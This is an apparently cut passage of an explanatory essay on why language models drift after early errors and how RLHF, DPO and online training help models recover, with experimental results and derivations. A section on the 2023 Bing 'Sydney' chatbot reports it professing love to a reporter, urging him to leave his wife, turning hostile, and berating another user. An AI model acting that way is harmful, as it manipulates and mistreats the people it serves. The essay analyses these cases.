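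These results don't isolate human ratings as the cause. The experiment has no pair of models that differ only in whether people rated their outputs, and developers train reasoning largely with verifiable rewards. Whatever post-training Qwen3-235B-Instruct received to become an assistant did not prevent it from self-conditioning.

Thinking also helps less when the model has to read the mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to each problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On 569 questions from a general-knowledge test, Qwen3-32B scored 71% without the wrong solution and 41% with it. The strongest models lost much less. On 21 competition math problems, GPT-5 went from 91% to 85%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%.

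Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The models' new attempts were more similar in structure to the wrong attempt than solutions written from scratch were.

The wrong solutions came from a few open models, so the model under test was often reading another model's mistakes. But in another experiment, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, and its accuracy declined over the rounds. Taking the majority answer from independent attempts raised accuracy. The thinking models in the running-sum test may not have drifted because they could do the work without using their earlier answers.

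Thinking models can also complete very long tasks in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered directly managed at most six words. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. These results, from the leading models of 2025, are already hard to reconcile with the claim that errors must overwhelm any long output.

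### Errors that persist without multiplying

A model can also carry a single mistake forward without making any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, through a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a line with a running count of the records, a code and the sum of two numbers, and flag any repeated code. Left alone, it got the count right on all 8,000 lines across 20 runs.

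Serval then added ten to the count in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 lines later. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model's count became correct again within two lines in all 20 runs.

Every line of the ledger after the change is wrong when checked against the true count. But by Sinha and colleagues' single-turn score, the model made no further mistakes, since each count was the previous one plus one. Tests that count only wrong outputs can't distinguish a model that carries one mistake forward from one that keeps making new ones. The two problems need different remedies, because one reliable correction may be enough to fix a carried mistake. It's uncertain whether that would work here, because in a related test that added irrelevant text before each message, a single reminder sometimes had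 no visible effect on the count.

The ledger also gave a clear example of errors increasing without any earlier mistake. The rate of errors in spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per line in the first half of the runs to 1.1% in the second. It still rose when Serval counted only lines with an error-free history, although that comparison is based on five late errors on each of two machines. Length, or the growing number of codes to keep track of, is a likelier cause than self-conditioning. Inserting irrelevant text before every message of the 400-line task was also enough to make the count go wrong in all 20 runs.

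Documents can deteriorate in the same ambiguous way when a model edits them repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tests 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The paper describes these errors as compounding, but a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction would give the same total without any drift.

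### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested a setting closer to everyday use. They split 600 complete requests into fragments, and a simulated user, itself a language model, revealed at most one fragment per turn. The requests covered programming, database queries, tool use, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. In one conversation, the user first asked how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt.

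Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the request was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, since the models kept 95% of their original score when the researchers listed all the fragments in one message.

The models had mostly become less consistent. Their score in a good run, at the 90th percentile, fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same request more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi report that models guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on it even after the user supplied facts that contradicted it.

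The loss is probably due in part to an early error spreading through the rest of the conversation. But a gradual build-up of errors should get worse with length. The loss was already there in conversations of two turns, and splitting a request into more fragments made little difference.

Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from the earlier conversation. At the end of the chat, the simulated user restated the whole request and the model tried again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 91% when it received the same list of requirements with no prior conversation. The request was complete in both cases, so the remaining 14 points must come from the conversation still in the context. These chats were fairly short, so the model's own wrong attempts are a more plausible cause than length. Restating the request recovered about half of the loss for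 both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The study's two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, lost about as much as the others. Laban and Hayashi suggest this is because reasoning models write longer replies, which contain more assumptions. A model can recompute a running sum from the words the user has named, but reasoning can't supply a fact the user hasn't mentioned yet, so the model should wait or ask for it.

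Training can improve a model's answers to split requests. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that uses only a model's behaviour on complete requests as a guide to correct answers. Without human ratings of the answers, the method raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 45% to 72% on split requests.

#### What newer models score

The problem has shrunk a little. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Philippe Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

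Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same requests and tested eight models, some of them from 2026. The average score was 92% when the request came in one message and 55% when it came in pieces. The table gives three of the newer models' scores, in per cent, first for the single message and then for the pieces.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Database queries | Tool use |
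|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

None of the three was its developer's strongest model by the end of 2026. They have nearly closed the gap on programming, and Chen and colleagues think recent work on coding assistants may be the reason.

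Drift may not fully explain the low database scores. Five of the eight models, old and new, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks when the request came in pieces. Models drifting separately would be unlikely to score so similarly, so something in the split tasks may be responsible. The comparison also used the original request rather than a list of the fragments, so it doesn't rule out an effect of rewording.

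Chen and colleagues then had the simulated user propose a change and withdraw it. Accuracy fell by another 8 points, and about 60% of the new wrong answers contained the withdrawn detail. The pattern resembles self-conditioning, but the misleading text came from the user. When a single message contained both the proposal and its withdrawal, before the model had written anything, accuracy fell by about 7.5 points. Most of this drop evidently doesn't depend on earlier output from the model, so exposure bias can't be its main cause.

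#### Finding the mistake

If an early misreading persists, it would help to locate it. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) studied this using twenty questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to find a hidden target. If the model misreads an answer, it may rule out the target. After a wrong guess, their method, Loci, calculates the probability that the model's interpretation of each earlier answer excluded the target. It then drops or rechecks the interpretations most likely to have done so and keeps the rest.

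When Llama 3.1 8B generated the questions, Loci needed about 8 further exchanges on average to reach the right target, compared with 20 for the best of the simpler methods and 42 for starting over. Morosini and colleagues also prompted Llama to identify its own most likely misreadings. When both methods rechecked every suspected misreading with the user, Loci's ranking led to the target with 41% less effort than Llama's.

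In this experiment, an excluded target stays excluded until something restores it. This guarantees that a misreading persists, so the experiment can't show how often models drift. It does show that a small model can detect that something has gone wrong and still be poor at identifying what. The method also depends on a finite list of possible targets, which few ordinary conversations provide.

### The Sydney conversation

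The best-known case of a chatbot behaving erratically can be interpreted in more than one way. In February 2023, *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose spent more than two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and became known as Sydney. The chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, takes this as an example of compounding error. The training documents almost certainly didn't include a reporter coaxing a chatbot to explore its dark side, so the longer the conversation went on, the further the model got from its training data and the more erratic it became. Microsoft then limited chats to five rounds, which is a sensible remedy if length is the problem.

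Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #1*, went through the published transcript and came to a different view. The chat began with routine questions about the chatbot's name and rules. Then Roose asked what its "shadow self" would be like (in Jungian psychology, the hidden part of a personality), and the chatbot wrote about wanting to break its rules. Mowshowitz considers this a very good response to the question.

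Roose asked what destructive acts might satisfy such a self, and it listed some. When he pressed further, its replies became hostile and it asked him to end the conversation. He regained its cooperation with easier questions and said he was its friend. When he then asked for a secret it had never told anyone, it replied that it was in love with him.

On this reading, the chatbot stayed close to its training data throughout. Fiction has many machines with forbidden wishes, and a declaration of love is a plausible secret at that point in such a story. The five-round limit is consistent with this reading too, since a dramatic scene also takes several turns to set up.

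The last part of the conversation fits Lee's account better. Roose said he was married, and the chatbot kept returning to its love for him whatever he said. By then its own declarations filled much of the context, as the wrong sums did in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. But an obsessed character would repeat itself in the same way, so the transcript alone can't show whether the model had drifted or was playing the part well.

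A less famous exchange from the same weeks is a clearer example of an error that grew. A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, argued when the user disagreed, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and finished by writing, "You have not been a good user." The quarrel began with the chatbot's own mistake about the date, and the user had not asked it to play a hostile character.

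It is unclear how much human feedback had shaped Sydney. Mowshowitz quotes a hypothesis from the writer Gwern that Microsoft rushed out a GPT-4 model fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without any RLHF. Gwern pointed to Sydney's tendency to repeat itself, which is common in models trained only to predict text. Gwern was speculating from outside the company, but if the hypothesis is right, Sydney is an example of what imitation produces without human feedback.

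## How do ratings of a model's own outputs correct it?

When a language model writes several answers to the same prompt, some will contain mistakes, and a few of those will go on to correct them. Developers can use ratings to make the better answers more likely, including those that recover from a mistake. Behaviour cloning can teach recovery only if its examples include recoveries. But a rating doesn't show what the model should have written, so RLHF mostly strengthens recoveries that the model already produces occasionally.

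### From word overlap to human choices

The idea of scoring a model's own text predates the use of human ratings. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named exposure bias and tried to remove it. They considered methods like DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches, but concluded that it is generally intractable to compute the best next word after what the model has written so far. A more tractable method puts some of the model's own words into the context and keeps the original text as the target. If the original reads "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice.

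Ranzato and colleagues instead let the model finish its sentence, then scored the sentence by how many words and phrases it shared with a human-written reference. Training made the sentence's words more likely if it scored higher than expected and less likely if it scored lower. This failed when the model started from random weights, because with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, almost nothing it wrote earned a useful score. So they trained the model by imitation first, then used the score to train only the last two or three words of each sentence, and gradually extended this backwards to the whole sentence.

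Scores rose from 13.0 to 16.2 for writing headlines and from 17.7 to 20.7 for translating German into English. But the model had both practised on its own words and trained directly on the measure used in the test. The method that takes less compute makes only the first of these changes. It achieved most of the gain in translation (20.1) but did worse than plain imitation on headlines (12.2), so these results don't show how much the practice alone helped. The choice of score did matter, since headline models trained on one measure of word overlap did worse than plain imitation on another.

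Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward formula with people's choices to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A second neural network learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward for the rest of the training, so people had to judge less than 1% of the learner's experience. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone demonstrating a backflip or writing a formula for one.

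An experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows that the reward model can suffer from the same mismatch as an imitator. They collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. On Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Software made the comparisons using the true score, so human error wasn't the cause. The player had improved until it reached situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the predicted reward was unreliable. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the player trains.

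### Fitting a reward model

Developers apply the same loop to language models. Raters compare pairs of responses that the fine-tuned model wrote to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains on new responses scored by the reward model.

OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to collect comparisons for InstructGPT and 31,000 for the final training step, according to Lambert. Raters often mark their preference on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", but developers usually reduce each rating to a choice of the better output before training.

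The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a different last layer, which puts out a single number instead of a probability for each token. It processes the prompt and the whole response before producing its score. Raters never supply such a number, so developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. They use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

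$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result because only the difference matters. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a probability of winning.

Developers train the reward model to give a high probability to the choices that raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the reward model scores the first response 2 and the second 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose the first and 1.31 when the rater chose the second. In the latter case, training narrows or reverses the gap between the scores.

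The gap between two scores therefore measures how reliably raters choose one response over the other, which can differ from how much the choice matters. If 95% of raters prefer the answer with a tidier layout in one comparison, and 95% prefer the answer without a dangerous mistake in another, the formula assigns a gap of about 3 in both cases.

### Training under a KL penalty

A language model that pursues reward alone can end up like the Pong player, with text that scores well only because it is unlike anything raters have judged. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. Suppose that the current policy $\pi$ writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and that training has made this response $k$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward after the charge is

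$$r(x,y)-\beta\ln k$$

and the objective is to make its average over prompts and responses as high as possible. The average of $\ln k$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the price. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, the charge on that response is $0.5\times\ln 10$, or about 1.15 points of reward.

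This objective has an exact solution. Define a new policy by multiplying each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective for each prompt into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\right)$$

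The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^{*}$.

The solution shows how far ratings can move a model. Suppose that the starting model recovers from some mistake with probability 1%, and the recovery scores one point above every alternative. With $\beta=0.5$, the recovery's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1/0.5}=e^{2}\approx 7.4$, and its new probability is

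$$\frac{0.01\times 7.39}{0.01\times 7.39+0.99}\approx 6.9\%$$

So the model still fails to recover 93% of the time, even though everyone agrees on the ranking and training is perfect. A lower $\beta$ or a larger reward gap changes this greatly, as the table shows for the same one-point advantage.

| Starting probability of the recovery | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
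| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row follows from the multiplication because no factor can raise a probability of zero. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that RLHF with this penalty doesn't generate responses to which the starting model gives zero probability.

Language models give nearly every token at least some tiny probability, so true zeros are rare. The practical limit is sampling. The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real training learns only from responses the model happens to write. A recovery with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 attempts at a prompt. One with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly never appear and so never earn a reward, which puts the 2.2% in the table out of reach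 by this route. Its probability may still rise, because the same weights produce every response and rewarding recoveries on other prompts can make this one more likely. The formula treats each prompt separately, so how well this works has to be measured by experiment.

### How ratings act on drift

Take the model from earlier that sometimes names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Suppose it gets the answer right 90% of the time. In the other 10% it writes "Sydney", and after doing so it corrects itself one time in ten. Suppose also that raters know the right answer and the reward model assigns 2 points to a correct answer, 1 to a corrected one and 0 to an uncorrected one. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy looks like this:

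| Response | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 | 90% | 99.7% |
| "Sydney", then a correction | 1 | 1% | 0.15% |
| "Sydney", with no correction | 0 | 9% | 0.18% |

The model now makes the mistake about 0.3% of the time, down from 10%. When it does, it corrects itself 45% of the time, up from 10%. Corrected answers are rarer overall only because the model makes the mistake much less often.

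Imitation has trouble providing the second improvement because expert answers don't show what to write after "Sydney". When the model's own outputs are rated, some of them contain that mistake, and a response that recovers from it can score higher than one that goes on to describe Sydney's parliament. Ratings can make the learner both less likely to go off track and more likely to get back on.

However, as the model gets better at avoiding a mistake, it gets less practice at recovering from it. About a hundred in a thousand responses from the starting model contain "Sydney", which gives the model a fair amount of practice at correcting that mistake. By the end of training, only about three in a thousand do. This is harmless as long as the mistake stays rare, but after training a user or a document can put the same false statement into the context, and the model then has to recover from it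 with little practice.

### One score for hundreds of tokens

The reward model gives a whole response one score, which doesn't identify the tokens that helped or hurt. The training algorithm has to work that out, a problem researchers call credit assignment. *SCAR* (2025), a paper on a method for dividing up the reward, attributes the difficulty to scoring only finished text.

The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, compares a response's score with an average and raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens together. In the Sydney example, the starting model's average score is $0.9\times2+0.01\times1=1.81$. A corrected answer scores 1, which is below average, so REINFORCE makes every token in it less likely, including the correction. It pushes uncorrected answers down harder because they score 0. The correction therefore becomes more likely relative to leaving the error in place, but this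 way of teaching a model to correct itself is indirect and needs many samples.

Ranzato and colleagues created a better baseline by training a small predictor to estimate the expected score at each word. Before the model names a city, the expected score is 1.81. After it writes "Sydney", the expected score falls to 0.1, because nine out of ten such answers go uncorrected. If the model then corrects itself and earns 1 point, that score is 0.81 lower than expected before it wrote "Sydney" and 0.9 higher than expected before it began the correction. With this baseline, a single response makes the mistake less likely and the correction more likely.

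Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most of the early successes of RLHF, uses a learned estimate of this kind, called a value function. PPO works only as well as this estimate, and when a model rarely makes a particular mistake, there are few examples from which to learn what usually follows it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, does not use a value function. It compares each response's rating with the average rating of several responses to the same prompt, so it again uses a single baseline for the whole text.

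Other researchers have tried to get more detailed rewards from the same choices. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes a reward model that scores short, meaningful stretches of text. The model learns only from raters' choices between whole responses, so it has to infer from many comparisons which stretches mattered.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026) instead divides one score among the sentences of a response and then among the tokens in each sentence. The shares are never negative, so the score of the whole response still determines whether its sentences become more or less likely. A sentence with a larger share changes more, but even a good sentence can't become more likely if the whole response scores below expectation. Researchers were still publishing such methods in mid-2026, which suggests that credit assignment remains an open problem.

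People could judge smaller pieces instead, but Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned less from each comparison when clips were shorter, though it learned more per frame. With very short clips, people also spent much of their time working out what was going on. A rater who sees one sentence from the middle of an argument would presumably have the same trouble.

### A judgement compared with a correction

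A rater's choice is evaluative feedback, which indicates how good an output was. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies comparisons as evaluative even though they involve two outputs, and contrasts them with corrective feedback. Corrective feedback, such as DAgger's labels, shows the learner what it did wrong and how to fix it.

A choice between two responses provides much less information than labels for each token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a label that names the right next token can carry up to about 17 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An expert who labelled every position in a 500-token response could provide up to about 8,300 bits. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, however long they are. If the reward model already gave the first a 73% probability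 of winning, the choice carries 0.84 bits on average. Labels usually carry less than the maximum because grammar and context make most tokens easy to guess, but the difference is still large.

The difference between rating and demonstrating matters most when neither response recovers from an earlier mistake. A DAgger expert would write the right continuation for the learner to copy, but a rater can only pick the less bad of two failures. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robots that learn from people, notes that a learner given such limited information depends heavily on its own exploration. A language model explores by sampling, so if it rarely samples a recovery, raters rarely have one to choose.

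Besides being cheaper, comparisons can in principle take account of whether an error is recoverable, which determines how much harm it does. DAgger's basic measure of error counts every departure from the expert's choice as equally wrong, so writing "Sydney" where the expert would have written "Canberra" counts the same as using a harmless synonym. A rater who reads to the end can see that the first ruined the answer and the second made no difference.

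Developers can also get corrections for every token by using a machine as the expert. In on-policy distillation, which Lambert connects directly to DAgger, the student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model gives probabilities for the next token at each position. Training makes the student more likely to write tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and less likely to write the others. Developers then don't have to spread one score over a whole response, and the teacher can give a high probability to a recovery that the student would rarely have written. But the teacher has to respond well to the student's mistakes, and it may continue them because they are in its context.

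### Drift across a conversation

Everything so far concerns drift within one response. Lambert explains that in the standard setup, each prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the model's response doesn't affect the next prompt. When the prompt is a conversation, its earlier turns are fixed too, and raters normally compare only the final reply.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) points out that this recreates the original mismatch at the level of turns. In a five-turn conversation, the training software takes the first four turns from the dataset, whichever assistant wrote them, and the model practises only the fifth reply. In use, the model writes all five replies. It may misread the request in its first reply and build on that misreading in the second, a situation it may never have faced in training, however many final replies people rated. Laban and Hayashi found that models in this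 situation held on to premature answers.

Rating every turn would help, but the usual method introduces a bias because the conversation always continues from the response that the rater preferred. Nobody finds out whether the model would have recovered from the worse response two turns later. The resulting conversations stay closer to good behaviour than the model's own would, much as ALVINN's human driver stayed in the middle of the road.

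Collecting these ratings is also difficult in practice because the rater has to write the next message as well as judge the replies, and the model has to be available to answer in real time. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether the same person should do both jobs, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

Newer methods let the model write a whole conversation and then optimise all its replies together. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes several of them as extensions of methods first used on single responses. Unlike the standard setup, these methods include the model's own earlier turns in training. However, they make credit assignment harder, because a single score may cover thousands of tokens across several replies. They also need someone or something to play the user.

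### Human ratings in current training

In 2022, training after SFT centred on human comparisons. By 2026 they are one of several sources of feedback, mainly because they are expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, while a judgement from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. The training algorithm can stay the same, because a reward model can be fitted to an AI's choices as easily as to a person's.

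In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale example, developers wrote a list of principles and had a language model choose which of two responses followed them better. More recently, developers have used rubrics, which are checklists written for individual prompts. If a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric may require exactly five, each from a different culture, and an AI judge checks the response against each item. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single correct answer, which verifiable rewards can't cover.

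AI judges cost less than human raters, but their feedback has different flaws. According to Lambert, human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are biased but have little noise. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but bias remains. If a judge consistently favours responses that resemble its own, more data will teach the model that preference more firmly. Some research suggests that it works best to send the hardest comparisons to people and leave the rest to AI.

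Leading laboratories still buy human preference data and regard it as a competitive advantage, but they don't publish enough detail to show how much it contributes. A fairly small contract might cost $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks. If developers retrain the model between batches, later comparisons can cover any new mistakes it makes. The Pong experiment suggests that they should.

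Several recent recipes also use separate stages to train on rewards and to produce the finished model. Developers train a set of specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combine them into one model through on-policy distillation. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. The final model still trains on text it generates, but human preferences may reach it only through a teacher that was trained on them.

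## Does the benefit come from the ratings or from learning on the model's own outputs?

In RLHF, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, people judge the model's outputs and the model trains on text it wrote itself. Either difference could explain why RLHF helps. Experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed suggest that training on the model's own text is useful with several kinds of feedback, including automatic checks and a teacher model's probabilities. But most of the experiments without human ratings use mathematics or puzzles, so they don't settle whether this holds for essays or conversations.

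### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can use human comparisons without having the model write anything during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a language model to a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model.

DPO rearranges the solution to the RLHF objective, so that a response's reward follows from how much more probable it is under the best policy than under the starting model:

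$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. If a rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the formula becomes

$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

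DPO trains the language model to maximize the probability that this formula gives to the raters' choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved the probability of the other. Then $\Delta=0.5\times\ln 4\approx0.69$, and the formula gives a 67% chance that a rater would choose the preferred response.

DPO is an offline method, meaning it learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. Online methods, such as standard RLHF, keep sampling new responses from the current model.

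### Why does online training do better?

In several comparisons, online methods have beaten offline ones. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain why this is puzzling. The reward model learns about human preferences only from the same preference data that DPO uses. Fitting a reward model can lose some of that information but can't add any. Sampling from the language model can't add any either, because no person rates the new samples. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, when policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards, online and offline methods arrive at the same policy.

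They also doubt the usual explanation from imitation learning, that the learner practises recovering from its mistakes, because a language model can't delete what it has written. This objection is too strong for tasks where a written correction is good enough, but it is more convincing for the short summaries they tested, which have little room for corrections.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models, and human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained an offline and an online version of the model with DPO's loss, so that only the data differed. The offline version learned from the original comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. When GPT-4o judged the results, the online version's win rate was about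 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. A round of online training with no further human data also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, the results hardly changed. This casts doubt on the idea that redundant samples help by making the right policy easier to find, even when the existing data already determine it. Online training also improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data.

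A third explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, is incomplete. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model picked good summaries from a set of candidates better than a DPO-trained model used as a judge. But the reward model was also better on new comparisons similar to those both models were trained on, so something else must explain why it learned more from the same data.

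They favour the explanation that judging an output can be easier to learn than producing one. For example, a model can judge a route through a maze by learning only that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce a route it needs to learn which way to turn at every junction. On this account, the reward model finds a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well by that rule. DPO chooses from a much larger set of policies, many of which fit the comparisons without following any simple rule.

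Some evidence from summarisation supports the idea that online training helps because judging an output is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked good summaries about as well as one as large as the language model. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging were no easier than writing. When they tested this with two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They then scored full-length summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary. A judge would have to memorise the references to do this, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

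The two-word test is weak evidence against the drift explanation, because a model that writes only two words conditions on almost none of its own text. The word-overlap test is better in this respect. But a reward model that must memorise reference summaries is probably a poor judge, and training against a poor judge should bring little benefit under any of the explanations. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations they reject may still account for part of the gap.

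The puzzle also disappears when developers collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, because those do add information.

### Coverage of responses

Song and colleagues had earlier offered a different explanation. The comparisons cover only some of the responses a model could give, and they argued that offline methods depend more on this coverage than online methods do.

They measure coverage by how much more often a policy gives a response than the starting model does:

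$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the starting model wrote the responses that people compared, and the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on such responses. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward minus its KL charge. Up to a constant factor, the gaps between the best policy and the learned ones are then at most

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\lesssim C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\lesssim C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

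$C_{\text{global}}$ is the largest value of the ratio for any policy, and $C_{\text{local}}$ is the largest value for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. These constants multiply the error because training can make a rare response common. If the starting model gives a response once in a thousand attempts, a mistake in that response's reward barely affects the average error, but the mistake matters a thousand times as much if the new policy gives the response every time.

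For text, $C_{\text{global}}$ is enormous. A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in $10^{15}$. $C_{\text{global}}$ covers every possible policy, including one that always gives that response, so it is at least $10^{15}$, and the guarantee for DPO is useless in practice. The bound for online RLHF is more useful because the KL penalty, together with a limit on the size of rewards, keeps the policy near its starting point. But this guarantee is meaningful only if $C_{\text{local}}$ happens to be reasonably small, and it can still be large. With a KL divergence of 1, a policy can give 10% probability to a response that was tens of thousands of times less likely in the starting model.

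DPO can fail to penalize a model for writing responses that nobody has rated. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and both the starting model and the best policy write only A and B. If we multiply the probabilities of A and B by 0.95 and give the remaining 5% to C, the factor cancels out in $\Delta$, so DPO's loss stays the same even though the model now sometimes writes C. In online RLHF, the model would sometimes write C during training and receive an infinite KL penalty, because the starting model never writes it. In a real language model, where true zeros are rare, the penalty would be large but finite.

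Song and colleagues used this idea to improve DPO. Their method, HyPO, samples responses from the current model and uses them only to calculate the KL penalty. No person or reward model scores them. On the Reddit summaries, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO. So the model's own outputs can help even without ratings, because they show where it has drifted from the starting model.

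HyPO still had a lower win rate than standard RLHF with PPO. Swamy and colleagues see this kind of result as evidence that coverage isn't the whole explanation. Their offline and online versions used the same form of KL penalty, and the gap between them remained.

### Replacing the raters with a teacher

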